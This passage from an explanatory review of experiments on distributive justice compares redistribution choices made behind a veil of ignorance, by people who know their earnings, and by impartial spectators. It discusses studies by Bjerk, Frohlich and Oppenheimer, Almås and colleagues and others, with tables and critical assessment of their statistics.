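| Hörisch, women | Units transferred | 3.69 | 5.00 | 74% |
| Frignani and Ponti | Dislike of a gap (γ) | 0.316 | 0.347 | 91% |
| Heufer and colleagues | Amount given to the lower payoff | 30.38 | 30.26 | 100% |

The studies use different measures, so small differences between their percentages mean little. Hörisch's overall result is almost the same as Frignani and Ponti's, though they seem to disagree about whether people behind the veil care about equality. Hörisch compared the same students' choices across conditions and found a small but statistically significant difference. Frignani and Ponti compared separate groups and found a difference of similar relative size, but could not rule out chance.

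The 100 percent in Xiamen arose because students who wanted more equality and students who wanted a larger total cancelled each other out, so it does not show that the students there cared only about themselves. Similarly, when a group of five has to agree on one rule, members with opposite views about inequality might settle on the floor that purely self-interested people would have chosen, even if several members were thinking about others.

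## How do choices change as people learn or earn their own position?

Most people change their minds about redistribution when they learn whether they will gain or lose from it. In an experiment in California, the typical student behind a veil wanted to pool about a third of everyone's earnings. Most students who already knew their earnings wanted to pool everything or nothing, usually whichever paid them more. But people who choose a rule together before they learn their positions often still support it afterwards, and many follow it even when nobody enforces it.

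### Pooling everything or nothing

Bjerk (2016), in *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*, paid 86 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions on subjects such as mathematics, vocabulary and sport. In each of six rounds, every student also proposed a share p of earnings to pool and divide equally. A student's final pay for the round was

(1 − p) × own earnings + p × average earnings.

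If p was 0.25, someone who had earned 12 tokens when the average was 8 would end up with 11. The experimenter drew one student's proposal at random and applied it to everyone in the room, so students had no reason to propose anything other than what they wanted.

Half the students made their proposals before they knew what kind of questions they would face or how much they would earn per correct answer, which ranged from 20 cents to $1.70. The other half made theirs after working and seeing a list of everyone's earnings with their own highlighted. Another 40 students saw the same list and then had five minutes to exchange anonymous messages before proposing.

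| What students knew | Pool nothing | Pool a part | Pool everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their earnings | under 15% | over 75% | under 10% |
| Their own and others' earnings | almost 35% | about 30% | just over 30% |
| The same, after exchanging messages | about 15% | about 55% | just over 30% |

Over 70 percent of students who knew they had earned more than the average proposed to pool nothing, while almost 60 percent of those who knew they had earned less proposed to pool everything. The students who proposed to pool only part mostly had earnings near the average, so they had little to lose by it.

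Bjerk concludes that most people behind the veil want redistribution as insurance against bad luck, not for the sake of fairness. The results clearly show that self-interest dominates once people know their positions, but they are weaker evidence about motives behind the veil, because a student who is willing to be fair before she knows what it will cost her may change her mind once she finds out.

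Insurance also does not explain why the median proposal was to pool only 35% of earnings. Pooling did not reduce the total, and students learned which proposal had won only after they had finished working, so the result could not directly discourage effort. A self-interested student who disliked risk and expected average earnings should therefore have proposed to pool everything. Perhaps many students expected to do better than average, or thought people should keep some of what they earned. The amount they said they would pay for a coin toss worth $100, a rough measure of their attitude to risk, did not predict their proposals.

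In another version, 35 students received random earnings without answering any questions. Those who knew their earnings were just as divided as before, so pride in having earned the money doesn't seem to explain why high earners refused to share it. Bjerk notes a similar result in *Preferences for redistribution and perception of fairness*, by Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2014). Their participants first chose a redistribution rule that would not affect them, then one that would affect them before they knew their place in the distribution, and finally one after they knew it. This design lets researchers estimate how much weight people give to different motives, but Bjerk points out that having just made an impartial choice may influence the selfish one that follows.

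Exchanging messages changed the high earners' proposals more than the source of the money did. Afterward, far fewer students proposed to pool nothing, while the share proposing to pool everything stayed the same. Almost all the change came from high earners. Bjerk did not save the messages, so we don't know whether the low earners appealed to fairness, sympathy or something else.

### Whether a veil makes people more generous

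The average proposal in Bjerk's experiment was 0.40 behind the veil and 0.50 without it, so ignorance if anything slightly reduced the demand for redistribution. Two earlier experiments also failed to find that a veil makes people more egalitarian. *Chance versus choice*, by Bone, Crosetto and colleagues, describes a 2004 study by Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen in which people chose from a small set of income distributions. People behind the veil did not always choose the maximin distribution, and they favoured it no more than people who knew their positions. In a 2003 study by Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann, one participant set a tax rate and another decided how much effort to make. Behind a veil, participants cared more about efficiency and placed tighter limits on taxation.

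Hörisch's students gave up more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew their position, but all her students without a veil knew that they had the better position. Bjerk also asked people at the bottom, who on average wanted much more redistribution than people behind the veil did. This difference can explain why these results seem to conflict with Hörisch's. A veil makes the rich choose more redistribution and the poor choose less, so its effect on the average depends on how many of each would be choosing without it.

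Rawls used the veil to stop people from tailoring principles to their own advantage, and in Bjerk's experiment it did so. Students who later earned more than the average had made much the same proposals as those who earned less. But with that bias removed, most of them proposed a moderate amount of redistribution rather than maximin, which would have meant pooling everything because pooling was free.

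### Learning one's rank gradually

People usually learn their own position gradually. A student who has just come third out of nine in a test doesn't know how she will do in the next one, but she can make a good guess.

In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) gave people this kind of partial signal. Thirty-four students in three groups discussed four income schemes, ranging from very unequal pay to the same pay for everyone, and chose one by secret majority vote. They then competed for places in the scheme by solving crossword clues or multiplication problems. After privately learning their ranks, they discussed the schemes, voted and competed again.

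To imitate a society in which incomes persist regardless of effort, the researchers carried over most of a student's first income, Y₁, into the second round. Only a fifth of the second round's pay came from the new result, Y₂, which made the total

Y₁ + 0.8Y₁ + 0.2Y₂.

All three groups chose the equal scheme in the first round and the most unequal one in the second. Wolf and Lenger interpret the two choices as a package that combines a secure and equal base for everyone with some reward for performance. Some students described it similarly in interviews, and one compared the result to a welfare state, where everyone has a minimum and then earns more or less according to performance. On this reading, the two votes together resemble a floor constraint.

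The experiment provides weaker evidence about low social mobility, though. Every group had chosen equal pay in the first round, so all students "inherited" the same income. Persistent inequality could influence the votes only if students anticipated it and voted to avoid it. Nor can the experiment show how learning one's rank affects choices, because the second vote also affected only a tenth of total pay. One student called that vote little more than a round for fun. Students' first scores were related to their second votes, but the difference in scores between supporters of the most unequal scheme and supporters of the equal one could have been due to chance. Wolf and Lenger acknowledge that they need a comparison group without inherited income.

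In *What motivates political preferences?*, Esarey, Salmon and Barrilleux (2012) gave participants a stronger signal by having them do three rounds of a spelling task before they proposed a tax on later rounds of the same task. Participants therefore knew roughly how good they were, though not exactly what they would earn. Bjerk notes that participants' stated economic ideology generally did not override their self-interest.

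Surveys suggest that something similar may happen over a lifetime. Bjerk found that Americans moved up or down the income distribution by an average of 19 percentiles between the ages of 23 and 25, but by only 10 between 45 and 47. As people become surer of their place, they should move towards strongly supporting or strongly opposing redistribution. In another survey, 7 percent of people in their early twenties chose the answer most opposed to government redistribution, compared with 16 percent of people in their early sixties. The share choosing the most favourable answer also rose, from 17 to 22 percent. The pattern was similar in the 1980s and the 2000s, so it probably isn't peculiar to one generation. But people may also become more set in their views as they age for reasons unrelated to income.

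### Living under the rule

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they earn, and that taking some of it to achieve a particular pattern of incomes violates their rights. If people come to feel this way when they see their tax bills, a rule that seemed fair behind the veil could lose support. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested this by having 28 groups of five work for their incomes. Eighteen groups first chose a rule, by unanimity or majority vote. For the other ten, the experimenters announced a floor constraint of $9,900 a year, with no group discussion.

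Every participant then corrected spelling mistakes in texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Pay rose more than proportionally with the number of corrections, so good spellers earned much more than poor ones. After the first round, the experimenters told each person her earnings and the equivalent annual income. Under a floor constraint, they then taxed everyone above the floor in proportion to earnings and used the money to raise the others to it. Participants saw their pay after tax, answered questions about the rule, and worked two more rounds.

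Support for the floor constraint hardly changed as people worked. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared 11 groups that had chosen a simple floor constraint with the 10 that had no choice. Of these 105 people, 68 ranked the floor constraint first before they started work and 66 did after the third round. Support for average maximization, the rule one would expect disgruntled taxpayers to prefer, rose only from 20 people to 24.

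People who paid the taxes remained about as satisfied with the rule as they were at the start. Their average satisfaction was 3.98 before the first round and 4.00 after the last, compared with 3.57 and 3.71 for people who received transfers. Of 101 people with enough answers to compare, 21 ended more satisfied than they began and 18 ended less satisfied. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people turn against redistribution as soon as they have to pay for it. It is weaker evidence about working life, where taxes are much larger and last for decades.

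People who had helped choose the rule were more satisfied with it at the start (3.94 against 3.33). By the end the gap had narrowed to 3.90 against 3.60, which could be due to chance. Among the people who had no say, only 15 answered the first question and 42 answered the last, so their average may have risen because different people answered, rather than because experience made them more satisfied.

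Deciding unanimously seemed to make people more confident in their rankings of the rules. In groups that did so, confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 on the five-point scale. It stayed at 4.04 in groups that decided by majority, and the small rise under an imposed rule, from 3.51 to 3.67, could be chance. But there were only five majority groups, and their members had started out more confident than the others, which left less room for a rise.

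### Whether choosing the rule made people work harder

Redistribution could also fail by discouraging work. A person whose income will be topped up to the floor has little reason to correct one more spelling mistake, because a higher wage reduces the transfer. The table shows the average number of mistakes people corrected.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group chose its rule: taxpayers | 7.51 | 8.32 |
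| Group chose its rule: recipients | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Experimenters imposed the rule: taxpayers | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Experimenters imposed the rule: recipients | 3.20 | 3.05 |

In groups that had chosen their rule, recipients corrected almost 50 percent more mistakes in the last round than in the first, which reduced the amount others had to transfer to them. Recipients under an imposed rule had just as much practice but did not improve. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that democratic participation makes people more productive, particularly those at the bottom.

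The evidence for this difference is less secure than the conclusion suggests. Counting taxpayers and recipients together, output rose from 5.82 to 7.02 corrections where groups had chosen their rule and from 5.70 to 6.02 where the rule was imposed. Only the first rise is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two rises differ. The published tests imply that a difference this large between them would occur by chance about one time in nine. For recipients alone, the figure is about one in 25, which is stronger evidence, but this was one of several ways of dividing the data. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also write that output fell under the imposed rule, but it rose slightly overall and fell only among recipients.

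Part of the difference in effort could also come from the rules themselves, because the two sets of groups did not always work under the same one. Everyone without a choice worked under a simple floor constraint. The output figures cover 85 people who had chosen a rule, too many for all of them to have been in groups with a simple floor, so some must have worked under a range constraint or a combination of floor and range constraints.

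Frohlich and Oppenheimer considered whether talking had just made the groups friendlier. They rejected this because the groups that had talked did no better in the first round, when any friendliness should have been strongest. Their argument is reasonable, but loyalty to the group might affect behaviour only once people see other members paying for them. Experimenters could settle this by letting some groups discuss the rules and then imposing one on them.

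People's agreement with the rule also predicted their output. Recipients who ranked their group's rule first rose from 2.55 corrections to 4.90, while recipients who preferred another rule fell from 3.33 to 2.73. The effect of agreement is hard to separate from that of participation, because 25 of the 37 people in the floor-constraint groups who did not rank that rule first were in groups that had no choice of rule. People who agreed with the rule may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their work.

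We can't tell from these results how much redistribution reduces effort, because every group worked under some form of it. Output might have risen faster without taxes. But in this experiment, a guaranteed minimum did not make output collapse over three rounds, even among the people who relied on it.

### An agreement nobody enforces

The experimenters collected the taxes themselves, so a participant who regretted the rule could complain or stop trying but could not withhold the tax. Rawls relied on a stronger commitment, a "sense of justice" that he thought leads people to act on principles they have accepted as fair, provided others do the same.

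Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2016), in *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract*, tested whether an agreement behind a veil has this effect when there is no penalty for breaking it. At the University of Granada, 236 students worked in pairs, earning €0.15 for each word they turned into a number code. The computer randomly gave one member of each pair ten minutes for the task and the other six. Each student then privately decided how to divide the pair's earnings, and could claim everything. The computer carried out one of the two decisions at random.

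In two of the three versions, the pair had to agree on a rule for the division before either knew who would get the extra time. Some pairs exchanged proposals without talking, and others used an anonymous chat. If they failed to agree, they would leave the experiment with only a €3 fee. Every pair agreed, but the students knew that the agreement would not be binding.

One of the rules separated luck from work. Each person kept what she had produced in the first six minutes, and the pair split what the luckier one produced in the last four. Suppose the student with ten minutes codes 42 words in the first six and 28 in the last four, while her partner codes 36. Under this rule, they get the value of 56 and 50 words. If each kept everything she produced, they would get 70 and 36, and an equal split would give them 53 each.

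The table shows the percentage of students who agreed on each rule beforehand and the percentage who chose the matching division afterwards.

| Division | No agreement: chosen | Proposals: agreed | Proposals: chosen | Chat: agreed | Chat: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only the product of the extra time | 16 | 58 | 40 | 58 | 41 |
| Equal shares | 23 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 21 |
| Each keeps her own product | 23 | 15 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
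| In proportion to words per minute | 10 | 13 | 10 | 21 | 17 |
| One person takes all | 14 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Some other percentage | 15 | | 6 | | 7 |

Behind the veil, most students wanted to cancel out the luck of having more time while letting people keep the rewards of their work. Only 16 percent of the Granada students divided the money this way without an agreement, compared with about 40 percent with one, a statistically significant difference. The experiment by Bone and colleagues found only modest support for a similar principle, so the preference behind the veil may depend on how the choice is set up.

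The agreement therefore influenced people, but not all of them kept it. Even if everyone who chose this division had agreed to it beforehand, about three in ten of those who agreed must have chosen something else. But even students with only six minutes gave something up by keeping the agreement, since they too could have claimed the whole amount. This division was no more common after the chat than after the silent exchange of proposals, though Degli Antoni and colleagues report that discussion increased compliance overall.

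In the statistical analysis, the effect came entirely from students who had agreed on this rule. Students who had agreed on a different rule were no more likely to choose this one than students who had never been behind a veil. This suggests that the content of the agreement mattered, not just a general mood of fairness. It isn't proof, because students who favoured the rule all along were also more likely to agree to it, and students saw a reminder of their agreement on the screen where they made their final decision. No pair made an agreement while knowing who had the extra time, so we can't tell whether a promise made behind a veil is any more binding than an ordinary one.

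### Reflection without a promise

People might also act more fairly after being behind the veil because they have thought about what is right, even if they have made no promise. Kurschilgen (2023) studied this in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* with 640 participants in Bonn, half of whom made decisions that affected another person's pay.

Each decision-maker faced 36 choices between two ways of dividing tokens with another person. One option always gave her 10 tokens more than the other. By giving up those tokens, she could raise the other person's pay in some choices and cut it in others. Before anyone knew who would be making the decisions, some participants privately judged which option was morally right in each of the same 36 choices. Those who became decision-makers saw their earlier answers on screen when they made the actual decisions.

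Stating an opinion first made people considerably less selfish. On Kurschilgen's measure, they sacrificed an average of 71 tokens, compared with 37 among people who had not been asked for an opinion. It also made their choices more varied, raising the standard deviation from 33 to 44 on the scale between favouring equality and favouring a larger total. Both effects were similar when participants could see that most earlier decision-makers had chosen selfishly.

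Two of the choices show how people could become both less selfish and more divided. In the first, a decision-maker could keep 110 tokens and leave the other person with 120, or accept 100 so that the other person got 204. In the second, she could keep 90 and leave the other person with 180, or accept 80 to cut the other person's pay to 96. Someone who wants the largest total sacrifices tokens only in the first case, and someone who wants the smallest gap does so only in the second. A selfish person makes neither sacrifice. Someone who follows maximin also makes neither, because the decision-maker is already the poorer of the two and each sacrifice would make her poorer.

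Of the people who had stated their opinions, 47 percent leaned towards the larger total, 18 percent towards equality and 18 percent towards maximin, while 14 percent thought it right to choose the option that paid them most. When real money was at stake, most moved towards the selfish options but still favoured the same ideal. Self-interest therefore made their choices more alike than their opinions had been. Reflection weakened this shared motive, which revealed the disagreement about ideals.

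The polarization in Bonn differed from that in Bjerk's experiment, where people who learned their earnings split into those who would gain from redistribution and those who would lose. In Bonn, people in the same position disagreed about what was right, and much of that disagreement was between men and women. After stating their opinions, men moved towards choices that increased the total, and women towards choices that reduced inequality.

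The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the veil, because nobody gave an opinion after learning their role. People may also have made sacrifices to avoid contradicting what they had called right a few minutes earlier, which the screen showed them. An experimenter could check this by hiding the earlier answers from some participants and asking others for their opinions only after they learned they would be making the decisions.

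## What do people choose for others when they have no stake?

People who divide money between strangers, with no stake of their own, often choose more equality than people behind a veil. In one experiment, 58 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Norwegians split money equally between two workers, even though doing so destroyed a third of it. Only 14 percent of Hörisch's students in Mannheim chose the equal split behind a veil, where the rate of loss was the same.

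An impartial spectator divides payoffs among other people, and her own payoff does not depend on the decision. The idea goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith. Neither a spectator nor a person behind a veil can knowingly favour herself, but the person behind the veil will occupy one of the positions and may get a bad one. The spectator runs no such risk, so fear of ending up in a bad position can't explain her choices.

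If people reasoned as Harsanyi thought they should, they would choose the same way with or without a stake, because a self-interested person behind the veil would rank divisions in the same order as a utilitarian spectator. Anyone who chooses differently in the two positions must be departing from Harsanyi's reasoning in at least one of them.

### Two workers and six dollars

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) recruited about 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway for *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*. They also hired workers online to do short tasks, matched them in pairs, and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Each spectator decided whether to move money between the workers in one real pair.

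The researchers did not announce the pay before the work, so spectators had no reason to worry about discouraging effort. They told spectators that the workers would not learn who had started with the money, and they did not reveal the workers' nationality.

Each spectator saw one of three versions. In one, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In another, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but each dollar given to the unlucky worker took two dollars from the lucky one. Spectators in that version could give the lucky and unlucky workers $6 and $0, $4 and $1, $2 and $2, or $0 and $3, respectively.

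| Version | Americans who split equally | Norwegians who split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, free transfers | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Performance, free transfers | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery, costly transfers | 58.1% | 76.0% |

The source of the inequality affected choices much more than the cost of reducing it did. Almås and colleagues measured inequality as the gap between the two workers' pay divided by their total pay, which is 0 for an equal split and 1 if one worker gets everything. Basing the $6 on performance raised this measure by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Making transfers costly raised it by 0.011 in the United States and 0.049 in Norway, and neither of these increases was statistically significant at the usual standard.

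The researchers then estimated how many people held each of three views of fairness. Egalitarians want equal pay regardless of performance or luck. Meritocrats accept pay differences that come from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both.

| View of fairness | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
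| Other | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator made only one choice, so these are estimates for whole populations. The share of meritocrats is the percentage who favoured the better performer minus the percentage in a separate group who favoured the lottery winner. The share of libertarians is the percentage who let the lottery winner keep everything. Some of these spectators may have had no theory of property and just felt uncomfortable interfering with strangers' pay.

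Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in all three versions. The difference between the countries was larger than the political differences within them. Averaged over the versions, Norwegian conservatives left inequality of 0.32, less than the 0.40 left by Americans who were not conservative.

The version with costly transfers is the closest to the experiments behind a veil. Average maximization selects $6 and nothing, a floor constraint of $1 selects $4 and $1, and maximin selects $2 each. Most people in both countries chose $2 each, the maximin division. But with two workers, the equal division is also the best one for the poorer worker, so they may have chosen it because it was equal.

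A utilitarian could also have chosen $2 each. If each worker's utility is the logarithm of her pay, $4 and $1 is as good as $2 each, because ln 4 + ln 1 = 2 ln 2. With any stronger aversion to risk, $2 each is better. This requires the spectator to ignore everything else the workers own, which is a strong assumption when the sum is $6.

The effect of performance is harder to reconcile with either theory. Almås and colleagues point out that a utilitarian spectator should treat money won by lottery and money earned by good work alike, because the source of the $6 doesn't change the sum of the two workers' utilities. A spectator following maximin should do the same. Yet the share of Americans who split the money equally fell from more than half when a lottery had assigned it to less than a sixth when the better worker had earned it.

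### Sixty countries

The same pattern appears in most of the world, though responses to luck differ widely. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study on 7 September 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, which describes the published version, people on average accept inequality more readily when it comes from work than from chance, and the cost of redistribution matters much less.

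Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the working paper's figures for average inequality, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Inequality was 0.366 when a lottery decided who got the money, 0.678 when performance did, and 0.417 when redistribution destroyed half of every dollar taken from the winner. The cost therefore raised inequality about a sixth as much as performance did.

The newspaper also classes about half the participants as meritocrats, 30 percent as egalitarians and just under 20 percent as libertarians. These shares don't fit the averages if the researchers used their earlier method, because only about 20 percent of spectators would then have favoured the lottery winner. Average inequality in the lottery version could not have exceeded 0.20.

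Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that in a 2018 survey, Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and Chinese participants left the most. The libertarian view was most common in China and India, where most people opposed redistributing gains from chance, according to AlphaGalileo. Meritocratic views were more common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies.

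Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that people in different cultures may understand luck differently. In some cultures, people believe that everything happens for a reason. A spectator who believes this may not see a lottery win as arbitrary, so her choice not to redistribute the money doesn't necessarily mean that she accepts arbitrary inequality.

People also differ over what counts as earning something. In *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues report two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, who widely accepted extreme inequality even when the winner had only slightly outperformed the runner-up. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for unequal circumstances that influence others' choices, because they can't be sure what those others would have chosen in equal circumstances. Most spectators outside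 the egalitarian minority seem to reward performance regardless of its source, although Rawls thought that even talent was a matter of luck.

Spectators might choose more carefully when dividing a month's pay than when dividing six dollars. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, asked 1,602 American adults to divide monthly earnings between pairs of people described by age, education, working hours and other facts. Some participants knew that one of the people was real and that a randomly chosen participant's decision would set that person's pay, somewhere between $500 and $5,700. Their choices were almost identical to those of participants making purely hypothetical decisions. Any one participant was very unlikely to decide the real person's pay, so this is only a partial test of high stakes.

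Most of these participants took intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. They had several facts about each person to consider, which gave them more reason to compromise than a spectator who knows only that one worker did better.

### Efficiency, the poorest person and the gap

An experiment with three people can separate concern for the poorest from dislike of inequality. Suppose the chooser receives 8 tokens whatever she decides, and can pick one of these divisions for herself and two others.

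| Division | Richest | Chooser | Poorest | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 7 |

Someone who cares about efficiency picks A, and someone who follows maximin picks B. Someone who wants the smallest gap picks C, though it leaves both of the other people worse off than B does.

In 2004 the economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel published experiments on conflicts of this kind. They found that a mixture of efficiency, maximin and self-interest could explain most choices. Two leading theories of inequality aversion missed important patterns. The more successful one, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, seemed to do well mainly because it often predicted the same division as maximin.

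Engelmann and Strobel's results suggest that many choices that look egalitarian come from concern for the poorest. But their choosers were not strictly spectators, because each was one of the three people receiving money and could compare herself with the other two even when her own payoff was fixed.

Fehr and Schmidt, with Michael Naef, replied in 2006 that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were economics and business students, who had chosen those subjects and learned early in their courses that efficiency is desirable. In the new experiments, students of other subjects cared much less about efficiency, and women were more egalitarian than men. The reply is a strong objection to treating the original participants' preference for efficiency as typical, but a weaker defence of inequality aversion, because someone who gives up efficiency to help the poorest may be following maximin.

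Evidence from broader samples mostly supports the critics on efficiency. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, describe a study by Daniel Müller and Sander Renes with a large and varied group of Germans. Half chose the egalitarian division, 40 percent chose the maximin one and only 10 percent chose the one with the largest total. Neither equality nor concern for the poorest clearly dominates, so these figures give some support to both sides of the dispute.

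In some experiments, spectators choose less equal divisions when equality costs the richer person more. In one by Hong and colleagues, each spectator divided tokens between two other people 20 times. The poorer person received an average of 47 percent of the total when each token they gained cost the richer person one token, 22 percent when it cost five, and 17 percent when it cost ten.

This seems to conflict with the tiny effect of cost in the United States and Norway. Part of the explanation is that the Americans and Norwegians faced a price of only two. The number of choices probably matters too, because Hong's spectators saw the price change from one decision to the next, while each American and Norwegian saw a single price and had nothing to compare it with.

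### The same choice from both positions

The contrast between Mannheim and the American and Norwegian samples suggests that the chooser's position matters, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Hörisch's participants were students, and they had a longer list of divisions to choose from. A proper comparison would give people from one population the same options in both positions.

In 2005, Stefan Traub, Christian Seidl, Ulrich Schmidt and Vittoria Levati had participants evaluate income distributions both as people who would receive one of the incomes and as umpires deciding for others. Participants knew the probability of each income in one version but not in another.

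When the probabilities were known, people were on average more averse to inequality as umpires with no stake than when they would receive one of the incomes themselves. About half became more averse when they switched to the umpire's role, a quarter became less averse and a quarter did not change. When the probabilities were unknown, the proportions were reversed, and people were on average less averse to inequality as umpires. Most laboratory veil experiments use known probabilities, so this experiment implies that umpires should usually be more egalitarian than people behind the veil.

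The reversal also complicates Andersson and Lyttkens's finding that hiding the odds made no difference, though their participants chose only from behind the veil.

In 2013, Fernando Aguiar, Alice Becker and Luis Miller compared how three kinds of impartial people would correct an unfair initial distribution. "Veiled stakeholders" would be affected by the correction but did not know how. "Involved spectators" had experienced an unfair distribution themselves but had no stake in the one they were correcting, and "detached observers" had no involvement at all. The detached observers proposed the fairest corrections.

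Attitudes to risk explained only part of the difference between the detached observers and the veiled stakeholders. They could not explain why the involved spectators, who faced no risk, also proposed less fair corrections than the detached observers. Having been through the situation seems to affect people's choices even when they have no money at stake.

A second experiment by Traub and colleagues, published in 2009, found much less difference between the positions. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that students in Hannover ranked 12 distributions of five incomes. Some students would receive one of the five incomes at random, and others chose for five fellow students. The table shows six of the distributions. A distribution scores 11 points for each first place and none for each last place.

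| Incomes, in thousands | Average income | Mean score behind the veil | Mean score as spectator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 35, 45, 90 | 48 | 9.67 | 8.80 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 47 | 9.40 | 8.65 |
| 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 6.45 | 6.03 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 5.50 | 5.30 |
| 7.5, 7.5, 35, 45, 90 | 37 | 4.28 | 4.88 |
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 64 | 3.37 | 4.02 |

Both groups ranked the two distributions with the highest minimum at the top and the one with the highest average near the bottom. Average maximization therefore predicted the rankings poorly in either position. Maximin predicted them well, but a floor constraint would too, because any floor between 8 and 35 also selects the distribution at the top of the table.

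Both groups gave a higher average score to incomes spread from 20 to 40 than to 30 for everyone, though the average income was the same. A person who disliked either risk or inequality should have preferred 30 for everyone, so neither group wanted equality for its own sake. The students behind the veil were slightly less tolerant of the distribution in which someone got nothing, as one would expect if they were thinking that they might be that person.

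### Interested players, veiled players and observers in Venice

In *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian (2023) put interested, veiled and impartial people in a single experiment. In each of 12 rounds, 180 students in Venice formed new groups of three. One member of each group became an observer with a fixed 75 points. The other two took a short quiz, in which the better scorer earned 100 points and the worse scorer 50. Chance then moved 20 or 40 points from one to the other.

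All three then voted on a tax rate between 0 percent, which left incomes unchanged, and 100 percent, which gave everyone 75 points. The tax did not change the total. In half the sessions, the two players knew when they voted which of them had scored better. In the other half they didn't, but they could see how chance had affected the better and the worse scorer, and they reported which one they thought they were. The table gives the average tax rate each kind of voter chose.

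| Incomes before tax (better scorer, worse scorer) | Knew they scored better | Knew they scored worse | Thought they scored better | Thought they scored worse | Observer, scores known | Observer, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 70 | 13% | 81% | 34% | 72% | 55% | 48% |
| 120, 30 | 13% | 85% | 47% | 78% | 64% | 60% |
| 140, 10 | 17% | 85% | 54% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| 60, 90 | 91% | 12% | 76% | 44% | 61% | 72% |

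Players who knew their position voted for whatever paid them more. Those behind the veil voted less extremely, but still partly according to where they thought they stood. Bernasconi and colleagues cite a similar effect in an earlier working paper by Leonardo Becchetti and colleagues, which compared spectators with stakeholders with and without a veil. Stakeholders cared more about equality behind the veil than when they were informed, but that result doesn't show whether they cared about it as much as spectators did.

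The Venice averages allow a rough comparison of veiled players with observers. In about three in four of the reports that leaned one way, players believed they had scored better, although only half of the players could have. Weighting the veiled votes by that split gives average tax rates of about 44, 55, 62 and 68 percent for the four rows. The observers in the same sessions chose 48, 60, 75 and 72 percent. They wanted somewhat more equality in every case, and the difference was largest when the incomes were furthest apart. The calculation leaves out players who had no idea which position they held, so the smaller differences could easily disappear if those players were included.

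The observers' votes were also a compromise between equality and merit. A 40 percent tax would have brought incomes of 120 and 30 close to the 100 and 50 that the players had earned in the quiz, and observers on average chose 60 percent or more. But they chose well below full equality, even though it would have cost them nothing and left the players' total income unchanged.

When luck had put the worse scorer ahead, observers were more willing to correct the outcome if the players did not know their scores (72 percent against 61, p = 0.033). Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that observers hesitate to take money from people who already regard it as theirs. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on the only significant difference in four comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. In a follow-up by Almås and colleagues with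 1,340 spectators, telling some of them that the workers already knew who had the money made virtually no difference to their choices.

### Why impartial people disagree

The simplest explanation is that generosity costs a spectator nothing. A student in Mannheim who chose the equal split behind the veil lowered her own expected payoff, while a spectator who makes the same choice reduces only other people's payoffs. A spectator may also be willing to gamble with her own payoff but feel she has no right to gamble with other people's.

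This explanation fits the experiments with known odds, and it can also account for the reversal when the odds are unknown. People who fear unknown odds have a reason to protect themselves behind the veil that they don't have as spectators. If so, whether a veil produces more or less equality than a spectator would choose depends on how much the experimenter's design frightens participants.

People behind a veil can also favour themselves if they expect to do well, which makes them want less redistribution. The Venice players were too optimistic about their quiz scores, and the students in Xiamen chose as if a fair coin were biased towards them. A spectator with a fixed payment cannot favour herself in this way.

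But spectators have biases too. In the Venice sessions with known scores, observers who had often been the better scorer in earlier rounds voted for more redistribution when luck had put the worse scorer ahead. They had no money at stake, but they seem to have sided with people like themselves. Observers also received a fixed 75 points, the same income everyone would have under full equality, so they might have voted for a high tax because their own income seemed normal.

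Spectators and people behind a veil can also face different moral questions. A spectator usually learns who did the work and who was lucky, and she can reward one worker for doing better. Someone behind a veil with a lottery has nobody to reward, and may think the draw has treated everyone fairly. An experimenter could separate these influences by having the same people divide the same sums as spectators, behind a veil and alone, with incomes decided by a lottery in some cases and by performance in others. If spectators were more egalitarian than people behind the veil only when a lottery had decided the incomes, their views about merit would explain more of the disagreement than their freedom from risk.

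## Which distributive rules do people accept in questionnaires?

People divide the same goods differently depending on why the recipients want them. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University to divide some fruit between two imaginary men. When the men needed the fruit for their health, 82 percent chose the maximin division. When the men just liked the taste, only 28 percent did, although the numbers in the two problems were identical.

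### Turning a rule into a story

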